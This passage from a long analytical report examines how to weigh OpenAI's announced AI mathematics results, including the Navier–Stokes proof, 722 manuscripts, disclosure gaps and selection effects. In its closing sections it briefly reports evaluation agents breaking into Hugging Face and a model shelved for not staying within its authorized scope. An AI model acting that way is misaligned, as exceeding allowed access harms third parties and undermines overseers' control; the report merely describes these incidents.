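OpenAI could have benefited from the pair's work in several ways. It admits to one, that the rumor prompted it to start. Believing that a problem is within reach helps in deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on it, but doesn't supply a proof. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It also says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts, which would have been a real but partial check.

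The possibility that the pair's work entered the training data is harder to dismiss. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex. When he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, he was told that it hadn't looked up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. De-identified drafts would still contain the mathematics, and the dates allow for it, since OpenAI began training the new model almost two weeks after the pair's breakthrough.

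The published proofs are the best evidence outsiders have of whether the model copied Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. OpenAI says the teams' proofs differ significantly, and its Euler result needs no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's does. A model that had simply absorbed their drafts would more likely have reproduced their theorem than proved a different one. Both teams used swirling flows that are symmetric about an axis, but many earlier papers had studied such flows. The model therefore seems unlikely to have copied its proof, though it may have learned something smaller from the drafts. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether it did, and outsiders can't inspect them. Axios pointed out that this uncertainty also makes it harder for researchers to trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work.

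### How much the staff and the agents contributed

By OpenAI's account, people steered this run much more than the unit distance run, in which a model reportedly wrote the mathematics in one go. They chose which problem to concentrate on, supplied the Euler solution, encouraged the groups to try different approaches and circulated the best ideas. OpenAI says these follow-up prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results. That makes the help less significant than a mathematician suggesting a new idea, but deciding which of thousands of partial results deserve more work can require expertise. It is unclear how much of that judgment came from Codex and how much from the staff. The manuscripts don't resolve this because they describe no method, as *The Positive Defect Problem* notes.

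The run also gives little evidence of how strong the model is on its own. OpenAI calls it "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra," but hasn't reported what 10,000 copies of Astra would have done with the same tools, prompts and time. The other Millennium problems can't fairly be counted as failures, because OpenAI moved agents off them once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

This run would be hard to repeat even if the model were released, because the model changed partway through and few outsiders could spend $6.5 million on one proof. Anyone who tried would also have to keep the agents from reading OpenAI's solution, which is now online. A better test of the model's general strength would use many problems and much less computation on each.

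### AGMAI's recommendations

Later in September, OpenAI said that the model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems," but did not name them. Mathematicians complained that they couldn't evaluate such a claim. OpenAI had approached several of them about forming an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent panel, with OpenAI's agreement, called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI says its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. They include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had helped check the unit distance proof, and Nikhil Srivastava, an organizer of First Proof.

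The panel asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on September 29, 2026, distinguishes papers that a person fully understands from papers that nobody understands yet. A mathematician who understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. If nobody understands it, the company has to supply much of what an author would normally provide.

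For each result, the company should name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also explain how it came to use AI on that problem. When it releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and say how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. These disclosures would give readers most of what they need to calculate a success rate and judge what it means.

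The other recommendations are mainly about making the work usable. Companies should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found those ideas independently. They should have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper and should formalize it where possible. AGMAI wants the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and companies to help pay for the work of understanding them.

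### 722 manuscripts and 4,000 problems

OpenAI released the results on October 6. The 722 manuscripts belong to 372 "families," each of which may contain a main result, alternative proofs and consequences. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. Another manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It claims that no nontrivial zero has a real part above 7/8, while the Riemann hypothesis says that they all have real part 1/2.

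OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If that is right, the model is very strong even without the organization and computing power behind the Navier–Stokes proof. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

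The result about the zeta function and a proof of an important special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, are two of the best-known results, but neither came from the standard procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The three-hour average is therefore a poor guide to what those two required.

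OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%. This is the closest thing to a success rate that OpenAI has provided for its work on open problems, but it is a rough estimate for several reasons:

- A family isn't the same as a solved problem. Some families report partial progress, and one family might answer more than one of the 4,000 questions.
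- OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved many lesser problems that don't appear.
- Some of the published proofs may be wrong.
- It is unclear how many runs each problem got.

A stricter estimate counts only results that a computer has checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported soon after the release that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, or 4% of the problems posed. OpenAI has promised more formalizations, so this number should rise.

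The three-hour average also covers only the published results. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours of Pro-level thinking in all, or roughly 32 hours for each family it published, which would still be remarkably little time for research mathematics.

How impressive the 9% success rate is depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, which is unclear. The company says it expanded these evaluations because the model had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. This explains why it needed open problems, but not why it picked these ones. The rate would be very impressive if experts had worked seriously on all of the problems, and much less so if OpenAI had gathered them from papers that mentioned them only in passing.

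### Errors and outside checks

Readers found mistakes almost immediately. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, repair proofs or clarify the conditions for a result to hold. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but a few days is far too short to check hundreds of research papers. OpenAI acknowledged that results without a formalization might contain errors. It records each correction as a new version and keeps the old ones public.

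The formalized results also need checking, because a formal statement may not match the original problem and Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of the 372 families for lemmas, constructions and methods that might be useful elsewhere. It records earlier work and formalization status for each family, but describes its judgments of novelty as provisional and leaves the validity of the new ideas to later research.

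AGMAI had not endorsed the findings, although Engadget described the results as "confirmed by" the panel. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reported that AGMAI regarded the release as the start of a process, because people still needed time to understand the work. OpenAI followed the panel's advice only in part:

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
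|---|---|
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Withheld them |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for 10 families |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Gave an average amount of computation |
| Formalize proofs where possible | Formalized about 42% of the main results at first |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
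| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had posed about 4,000 problems |
| Support efforts to understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

Withholding the prompts matters most for the claim about single agents, because a prompt can contain a hint, as Huang and Yang's first Olympiad prompts did, or reveal that a conjecture is false. If the prompts contain only the problem and some general instructions, publishing them would support OpenAI's account with little apparent downside.

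### Conjectures chosen at random

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) show how much a success rate depends on the choice of problems. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers and used language models to remove those that were already settled or that the papers' authors weren't actually proposing, which left 1,924. They then chose 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so nobody could pick problems that seemed likely to suit the models.

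They used three public OpenAI models in turn. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the ones Sol hadn't resolved, with Sol's attempts to build on, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the ones neither had resolved.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
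| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

Together the models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, or about 63%. When new copies of the same models reviewed these answers, 84% passed, or just over half of the 200 conjectures. No expert checked the answers, and a model may miss its own mistakes. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of newly solved open problems.

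Many of the answers were also less impressive than they sound. The model reviewers classified about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf," meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One was a graph with a single point. Such examples often seemed to work because the conjecture omitted a condition that its proposers had taken for granted. In other cases, someone had already proved the conjecture in a later paper. Astra Pro came last and worked on the conjectures the other models had failed to resolve. Its answers were usually longer and more original, and seven of its 11 proofs built on the earlier models' partial results.

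The public models' higher rate, 63% against 9%, does not show that they are better than the internal one. OpenAI's release includes claims about famous problems that specialists had worked on for decades, while many conjectures in recent papers may never have received a serious attempt. The study shows that a large number of "open problems solved" is weak evidence of a big advance, since a public model can propose answers to dozens of them for about a dollar each. The difficulty of the problems matters much more than their number, and outsiders can judge it for the 372 published families but not for the thousands of problems for which the model produced nothing.

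Running the same public models on OpenAI's full list would give a much better comparison. If Astra Pro solved half as many of the 4,000 problems with the same computation, the new model would be a clear but modest improvement. If it solved almost none, the improvement would be very large. OpenAI could run this test, but outsiders would need a list of the problems the new model failed to solve as well as those it solved.

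### The request to stop

AGMAI's recommendations begin by stating that the panel doesn't endorse testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use, and they ask AI companies to stop. The rest of the document describes what to do while the companies continue. It argues that human understanding of mathematics remains essential and that the community should direct its development. It also criticizes companies for using results to promote their models while leaving mathematicians to work out what the proofs mean and whose work should have been cited.

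OpenAI responds that it needs these tests to build the tools it wants to give scientists. It also says the public should know how fast AI is progressing and what to expect from coming models. Both reasons are sensible, but they don't require OpenAI to use open problems. A company could measure a new model on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, as First Proof does, without racing anyone to a discovery. But strong models may soon solve nearly all of these. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten in First Proof's October round. After that point, open problems may be the only mathematics hard enough to measure further progress.

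Companies can also pursue open problems with a model that other people can try. In the days before OpenAI's release, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians co-author six papers that solved five open problems. According to ETV Bharat, the mathematicians used the "Thinking Mode" in Meta's ordinary chat product. Because they guided the work, it doesn't show what Muse Spark can do alone. But anyone who doubts that the model is useful can test it on their own problem.

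When OpenAI published the manuscripts, it said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date. A release would make the October claims fairly easy to test, since three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking costs far less than running 10,000 agents. Mathematicians could choose new problems, give each one a single prompt and count the failures. But OpenAI hasn't named the model behind these results, so they would first have to confirm that they had the right one.

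## How much weight a claim deserves when outsiders cannot run the system

Until OpenAI releases the model behind its 722 manuscripts, people have to judge it by what the company chose to publish. They were in much the same position after the earlier announcements. The table compares seven cases, counting the Navier–Stokes proof and the October manuscripts as one because OpenAI credits both to the same internal model.

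| Case | Output checkable | Independent grader | Attempts disclosed | Compute disclosed | System fixed during the test | Later independent run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | Only on ARC-AGI-1 | Only on ARC-AGI-1 | Only on ARC-AGI-1 | Only on ARC-AGI-1 | No change reported | Only of a different model sold as o3 | ARC-AGI-1 score confirmed, FrontierMath score not |
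| OpenAI at the Olympiad, July 2025 | Yes | No, OpenAI hired the graders | No | No | No change reported | None | Outsiders accepted the proofs |
| Deep Think at the Olympiad, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No change reported | Only of the weaker subscriber version | Olympiad coordinators accepted the proofs |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Yes | Experts the companies consulted | Partly | Google only, in relative terms | Not OpenAI's | None | OpenAI's six proofs became five, one of Google's six is disputed |
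| Unit distance, May 2026 | Yes | Outside experts OpenAI invited | No | Only in a chart of repeat runs | Not stated | None | Experts accepted the proof |
| Ten results, August 2026 | Yes, in Lean | Lean check | No | Total cost of the successes | Not stated | Versions of Astra, on other problems | Proofs public, Astra on sale a month later |
| Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts, autumn 2026 | Yes, partly in Lean | Lean check for some, peer review unfinished | About 4,000 problems, runs per problem unclear | Tokens for Navier–Stokes, an average for the rest | Not for Navier–Stokes | None | Navier–Stokes theorem passed in Lean, three manuscripts withdrawn |

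The companies nearly always published work that outsiders could check, but they rarely said how many attempts it had taken. The fullest account of a run is also the oldest. ARC Prize wrote it about its own test of the o3 preview. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody outside the companies has since run the exact system behind any of the seven claims.

OpenAI disclosed more about compute in 2026 than it had in 2025, but it chose which figures to give. In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin found the $2,000 cost of the ten August results the most striking fact in the announcement. That figure covers only the successes, so it would be the same even if OpenAI had spent a hundred times as much on problems it never mentioned.

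### What repeated attempts can do

A made-up example shows why the number of attempts matters so much. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving a particular problem each time it tries, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that it solves the problem at least once in 32 runs is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

A system that fails 19 times out of 20 still produces a correct proof about 81% of the time if it gets 32 tries.

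A gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took five correct proofs. If a system had a 5% chance of solving each of the five problems in one run, it would solve all five with one run each only about once in three million tries. With 32 runs per problem, its chance of solving all five would be about 34%, and with 128 runs per problem, about 99%. Readers who saw only the five correct proofs could not tell how many runs the system had used.

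This calculation assumes that someone can recognize a correct draft. A system that picks one of its 32 drafts at random still has a 5% chance of submitting a correct one.

The 5% also has to be the chance of solving this particular problem, not an average over many problems. A system that always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others also averages 5%, but running it 32 times on each problem doesn't help. GPT-6 Astra looked more like this system in Epoch AI's repeated attempts at open Erdős problems, where it solved only a few but solved those on most attempts. For research problems, a company may gain more from choosing which problems to announce than from choosing among drafts, so the number of problems tried matters at least as much as the number of runs on each.

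### How far five proofs should change your mind

A second example, also with made-up numbers, shows how much a reader should learn from five correct Olympiad proofs. Suppose that before the announcement you think there is a 20% chance that a company's system can reliably solve Olympiad problems in a single run. If it can, there is a 90% chance that you will see five correct proofs. If it can't, the chance is 10% if the company used one run and 60% if it used heavy selection.

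Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is reliable once you have seen the proofs. With one run, it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

With heavy selection, the chance that an unreliable system would produce the proofs rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the probability that the system is reliable falls to about 0.27. The proofs barely change your confidence in this case because an unreliable system with enough tries would probably have produced them too, whereas without heavy selection they more than triple it.

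The company usually doesn't say whether the proofs came from one run or from heavy selection. If you think the two are equally likely, an unreliable system has a 35% chance of producing the proofs, and your confidence in the claim should be about 39%. If the company then reveals that it used little enough compute for you to put the chance of heavy selection at one in four, your confidence should rise to 50%.

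| What you know about the attempts | Chance of five correct proofs from an unreliable system | Chance that the system is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| There was one run | 10% | 69% |
| Compute was low, so heavy selection is unlikely | 22.5% | 50% |
| Nothing | 35% | 39% |
| There was heavy selection | 60% | 27% |

Having an independent grader matters much less than knowing the number of attempts. If you were only 95% sure that all five proofs were correct, your estimate would be 37% instead of 39%, so official marks would add two percentage points. Learning the attempt count can raise the estimate by 30 points or lower it by 12. The argument over who graded the 2025 proofs was therefore about one of the less important disclosures, at least for anyone trying to judge the systems.

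The final estimate also depends on the prior. A reader who started at 50% would end at 90% if the result came from a single run, and at 60% if it was heavily selected. A prior of 20% might have been reasonable for the Olympiad in mid-2025, but it would be far too low now that GPT-5.5 has scored 98% on a national Olympiad.

A company's silence about how many attempts it made is also weak evidence that some failed. A company that got five proofs from five runs has a good reason to report it, so silence suggests an estimate a little below 39%. The adjustment should be small because companies also keep quiet to avoid telling competitors how their systems work.

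### Reasons to trust the announcements

When a company publishes a bad proof, critics have everything they need to expose it, and they tend to do so quickly. OpenAI gave up one of its First Proof solutions within a week of the official answers coming out. It withdrew three of the October manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Most of the published proofs in the table that outsiders examined closely have held up, which is encouraging. The o3 preview's FrontierMath score is the only headline result for which OpenAI published no answers, and it still has no outside confirmation.

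Companies also have reputations to protect. OpenAI had outside specialists check its unit distance proof before announcing it, as you would expect if its earlier false claim about ten Erdős problems had hurt its reputation. But the risk of embarrassment only discourages claims that somebody could disprove. If OpenAI tried 1,000 problems before announcing ten results in August, it said nothing false, and no outsider could have known that it left out the other 990.

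Outsiders can't check an explicit statement such as "nobody gave the model hints," but employees know whether it is true, and some of them will eventually work elsewhere and could reveal that it was false. The statement therefore deserves more trust than a favorable guess about something the company never mentioned.

The third reason to trust these claims is that public systems later reached the announced level. Google says its subscribers had access to gold-level Olympiad performance by February 2026, Nvidia's downloadable models earned a gold-level score that July, and Astra solved seven of ten research problems in First Proof's test. People who dismissed the 2025 Olympiad results as a trick would have badly misjudged where AI was heading.

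When later public models can do what companies announced, that is good evidence that the announcements were right about where the field was heading, but weaker evidence that each one was accurate at the time. In a field that is improving quickly, an exaggerated claim will eventually come true too. A company could have announced in July 2025 that its model solved Olympiad problems reliably when it succeeded only one time in ten, and the public models of 2026 would have seemed to confirm the claim.

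### Reasons to discount them

AI companies make money when people believe their models are capable, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to justify a valuation of more than $1 trillion. We can't infer from the incentive alone how much any particular claim is exaggerated. The incentive would explain why the companies published their proofs but not most of their attempt counts, although a wish to keep methods secret would explain that too. Google also went against the incentive in August 2025, when it told subscribers that their version of Deep Think reached only bronze level.

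The choice of what to announce is a more serious problem, because it can mislead people even when every statement is true. A company that quietly entered five contests, with a 10% chance of a gold-level result in each, would have at least one such result to announce about 41% of the time. Its announcement would look the same as one from a company that had entered a single contest.

A company can disclose how many problems its system attempted without revealing its methods. According to The Indian Express, Google DeepMind researchers said in May 2026 that their AlphaProof Nexus system had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. If they had reported only the nine solutions, the claim would still have been true, but many readers would have imagined a much higher success rate.

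Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who wanted others to replicate OpenAI's October results, also says the company should publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Even then, readers would need to know where the problems came from. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed those problems itself, and OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. If they are right, the 4,000 problems may include many that nobody had tried to solve, and a model might tend to pose questions that suit its own methods. Mathematicians could infer little from its success rate on such problems about how it would do on theirs.

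The companies have also had to correct some of their claims. One of OpenAI's six First Proof solutions was wrong, as were three of the 722 October manuscripts, but those error rates aren't comparable. Experts concentrated on the First Proof solutions and could compare them with official answers, while most of the manuscripts have probably had few careful readers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

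Errors can also spread from one manuscript to others. A single sign error led to all three withdrawals, because two of the manuscripts relied on a construction from the third. Corrections like these are a reason to wait before believing an unformalized proof, but they are also a sign that outside checking works. They don't suggest that OpenAI knowingly published anything false.

In two of the seven cases, First Proof and Navier–Stokes, OpenAI changed the system during the test. The changes do not make the proofs less valid, but they mean neither result can be attributed to a single system.

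The table supports trusting the published mathematics and discounting what the announcements imply about reliability. But these seven cases are not a random sample, because they are famous mainly for having succeeded, and a company that tried something similar and failed probably didn't announce it. OpenAI was involved in six of the seven, so they are weak evidence of how other companies behave. They also come mostly from mathematics, where false claims are unusually easy to catch.

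Even a random sample of seven announcements would be too small to be reassuring. If 35% of all such announcements were fabricated, seven chosen at random would all be genuine about 5% of the time. So finding no known fabrication among these seven doesn't do much to guarantee that the next one is genuine.

### Should a proof come with an account of how the AI found it?

The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that mathematics needs a version of the ethical standards of experimental science. He proposed that anyone who uses AI agents to prove something should publish a detailed explanation of how they did it, along with the proof. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, and what prompts it had given the agents and when.

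Woit's reasons mostly concern how mathematicians work. If they know the method, they can use it on other problems or improve it. The details could help settle who had an idea first, though he admits that training data makes this difficult. They would also help journals decide what is worth publishing, because a result that someone got by typing "solve problem X" may deserve different treatment from one that took original human thought.

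He complained that such announcements had come with "no information at all" about how the companies got their results. That was too harsh for Navier–Stokes, since OpenAI had published the number of agents, the tokens and hours they used, and an outline of how the staff passed ideas between groups. But it hadn't published the prompts or a log of the run. After Bastounis and colleagues found that the Navier–Stokes manuscript and its Lean code didn't match, OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A full log would show whether they had.

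Three months earlier, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) had made a broader complaint. A working group of 16 researchers wrote it after a conference at Leiden University and published it on June 2, less than two weeks after the unit distance announcement. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The group objects that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper or the other information experts need to evaluate them. The publicity is timed to the market and arrives before mathematicians have had time to judge the work. The group also objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure how well their products reason in general.

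The working group advises policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases, because companies have a strong commercial incentive to "overstate the capabilities of their products." News coverage can add to the exaggeration. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* was about First Proof, whose organizers had solved all ten problems before the test began.

The complaint about missing papers fits some announcements better than others. OpenAI released its Olympiad proofs with no paper about the method, but its unit distance announcement came with a proof and a companion paper by outside experts. The complaint applies much more clearly to its October 26, 2026 announcement about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies most of particle physics. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove both that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense and that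 it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said that an unreleased model had proved existence, but it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it, so for two weeks outsiders couldn't even do an output check.

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the committee published the Lean code on November 10 and said the model had cleared the first part of the problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a "very important milestone." Woit disagreed with OpenAI's description of it. He pointed out that the official statement excludes the weak kind of existence proof he says OpenAI produced, unless the solver also establishes further properties. Lean can't settle this disagreement, which is about what the theorem amounts to rather than whether the proof is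 valid. If OpenAI had published the exact theorem on October 26, other experts could have raised the objection before the news coverage.

Woit's argument has a natural reply, which he partly concedes. Experimental scientists describe their methods so that others can repeat the experiment, but mathematicians check the proof instead. They don't ask an author how many attempts failed first, or whether the key idea came from a colleague. A valid proof of the unit distance result would still be valid if the model had failed 10,000 times before finding it.

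Secret methods may raise questions about credit, but they can't make a correct proof wrong. A correct proof isn't enough to establish a claim about the model, however, because it is only one observation of how the system behaves. Imagine three companies that publish the same proof. The first typed in the problem once. The second ran 10,000 agents and had its staff pass along the best ideas. The third had unknowingly trained its model on a mathematician's draft of the argument. A customer should expect very different things from the three models.

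OpenAI can't easily use the reply, because it presented the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence about AI. It wrote that it released the result "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models." A report on a model's progress is an experimental report, so readers can fairly ask for the setup, the number of trials and the failures. That makes reproducibility, which Woit treats as a minor concern in mathematics, the most important reason for his proposal.

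If a company published its prompts, outsiders could try them on new problems once the model was released, but they couldn't reproduce the original result before then. A company worried about competitors could post an encrypted log on the day of the announcement and decrypt it later, as First Proof's organizers did with their solutions. Readers would then know that nobody had changed the log since the announcement, though not that it was complete.

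### What to believe at each level of disclosure

When a company publishes only proofs, readers can reasonably believe the theorems once specialists have read the proofs, or once Lean has accepted them and someone has compared the formal statements with the original problems. Readers can also reasonably believe that the company's staff and systems produced the proofs in roughly the way it describes, unless there is specific evidence against that. But the proofs alone don't justify inferring a success rate. In the Olympiad example, this level of disclosure would move a 20% prior to between 27% and 39%. The proofs should count for more when no available system can solve the problem even with many attempts, because the company can't select a correct draft if there isn't one.

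It is reasonable to believe a reported success rate if the company also publishes attempt counts and meets three conditions. It must count every problem it tried and every run on each, say how it chose the problems, preferably before running the model, and either use one version of the system throughout or report each version separately. OpenAI's October release meets the first condition only partly and doesn't clearly meet the other two, so its rate of about 9% is a rough indication of how the model did on OpenAI's own list of problems. Even a complete count depends on the company's honesty, but publishing a false one is riskier than publishing nothing, because it is an explicit lie that an employee could expose.

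A success rate measured in an independent run deserves belief, but only for the version, harness, budget and kind of problem tested. Outsiders found that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems in First Proof's third batch, but only two of 68 open Erdős problems when Epoch AI's benchmark gave it one attempt at each. (Epoch AI's extra attempts outside the benchmark brought the total to five.) Both scores can be accurate because the Erdős problems were much harder and Epoch AI required every solution in Lean. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. A system that solves 75% of such problems would get ten out of ten about 6% of the time, so even a perfect score on ten problems doesn't show that a system almost never fails.

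Customers can't tell from an independent run of an unreleased model what they will be able to buy, as ARC Prize's test of the o3 preview showed.

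## What the gap does to capability assessment

"How good is AI at mathematics?" can be a question about frontier capability or available capability. Frontier capability is what the best existing system can do, even if only its developer's staff can run it. Outsiders have to estimate it. Available capability is what a particular user can do today, with the models on sale to them and the money and skill they have. It varies from user to user, so a student with a free chatbot account and the researchers who built ProofCouncil can get very different results from the same company's models.

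People who judge unreleased models by public ones underestimate them, while people who do the reverse expect too much of public models. In July 2025, a reader who judged the frontier by public models' Olympiad scores would have placed AI below bronze level, when two companies already had systems at gold level. That August, a subscriber who judged Google's new product by the company's gold-medal result would have overestimated it.

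### Which quantity to use

A mathematician deciding whether to pay for a model needs to know what released models can do, preferably on problems like their own. If the mathematician is helping a doctoral student choose a thesis topic, the frontier matters more, because the student will work on the topic for years and an internal model may already be able to prove what today's products can't.

An employer planning this year's work needs to know what available models can do at a price the business can afford. Unreleased models are a useful warning of what may come over the next several years, but they are a poor reason to cut staff now, because the product may arrive late, cost too much or refuse part of the job.

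What a regulator needs to know depends on the danger. If customers might misuse a product, the regulator needs to know what they can do with it. But a developer can also cause harm with no customer involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated the agents' behavior. To anticipate accidents like that one, a regulator needs to know what the developer's most capable models can do, including unreleased ones.

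Forecasters need whichever quantity their question is about. They often also need the delay between the two, for example to predict when an ability a company has demonstrated will start to affect jobs.

### Release gaps in the seven cases

The table gives two measures of the gap: how far the first version on sale fell short of the announced score, and how long it took for a public system from any company to match that score.

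| Announced result | Shortfall at first release | Months until a public system measured as high |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | 27 percentage points (15 below the cheaper configuration) | 12 |
| o3 preview on FrontierMath, December 2024 | About 15 percentage points, in different harnesses | At most 7, in a different harness |
| OpenAI at the Olympiad, July 2025 | Cannot be computed | 7, by Google's own test of its model |
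| Deep Think at the Olympiad, July 2025 | About 9.5 of 42 points | 7, by Google's own test |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Cannot be computed | Cannot be computed |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Cannot be computed | Cannot be computed |
| Ten results, August 2026 | Cannot be computed | Cannot be computed, though Astra went on sale after 1 month |
| Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts, autumn 2026 | No release yet | No release yet |

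The first row is the best supported because ARC Prize ran both tests. In December 2025 it measured GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5%, slightly above the preview's best score, for about $12 a puzzle, compared with an estimated $4,560 for the preview. The FrontierMath row relies on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Epoch AI tested through Google's app.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a shortfall for its Olympiad model, because they don't know which product, if any, is based on it. They can't calculate one for the research results either, because those are theorems rather than scores, and the solutions are now online, where newer models could find them.

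The average of the last column, about eight months, means very little. Two of the four entries end with the same event, the release of Gemini 3 Deep Think, and both drop from seven months to almost zero if Huang and Yang's pipeline counts as a public system. The average also leaves out Astra's quick release and the model behind the 722 manuscripts, whose gap is still growing. Leaving out unfinished gaps tends to make the average too short, because longer gaps are more likely to be unfinished.

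Some models may never be released, so they can't be included in an average gap length. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Anthropic never released one of its models from 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR came across it in the company's data and listed it as "Unreleased 2022."

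### What a user can buy back

The gap has four parts: the model, the harness, the compute and the safeguards. Users have the least control over the model. If a developer won't sell it, users have to wait or hope that a competitor catches up.

A harness can often be rebuilt. Huang and Yang did it within days of the 2025 Olympiad, and First Proof has published ProofCouncil's code. Rebuilding one takes programming skill and can go wrong, as it did with the academic harness that solved fewer of First Proof's October problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

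Users can buy more compute, up to the limits of a product and their budget. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the companies have "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) That figure is loose, but it isn't absurd for the most extreme case, since the Navier–Stokes run would have cost $6.5 million at public prices, or 10,000 times a $650 budget. For most of the 722 manuscripts, the compute advantage was probably small or nonexistent, because OpenAI says the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

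Safeguards are different because developers remove the ability on purpose. According to The Next Web, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. These filters are meant to stop the model from helping with attacks. Customers can't pay to remove them, though a developer may lift some restrictions for vetted users. Such safeguards should hardly affect a proof about graphs. They affect mathematicians mainly by delaying a release while the developer builds them.

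A gap can't be divided into separate shares, such as half from the model and a third from compute, because the effects of these factors depend on one another. For example, a harness that keeps a weak model from running out of context may add little to a stronger model that can finish the task within a single context window.

### How trackers handle models nobody can run

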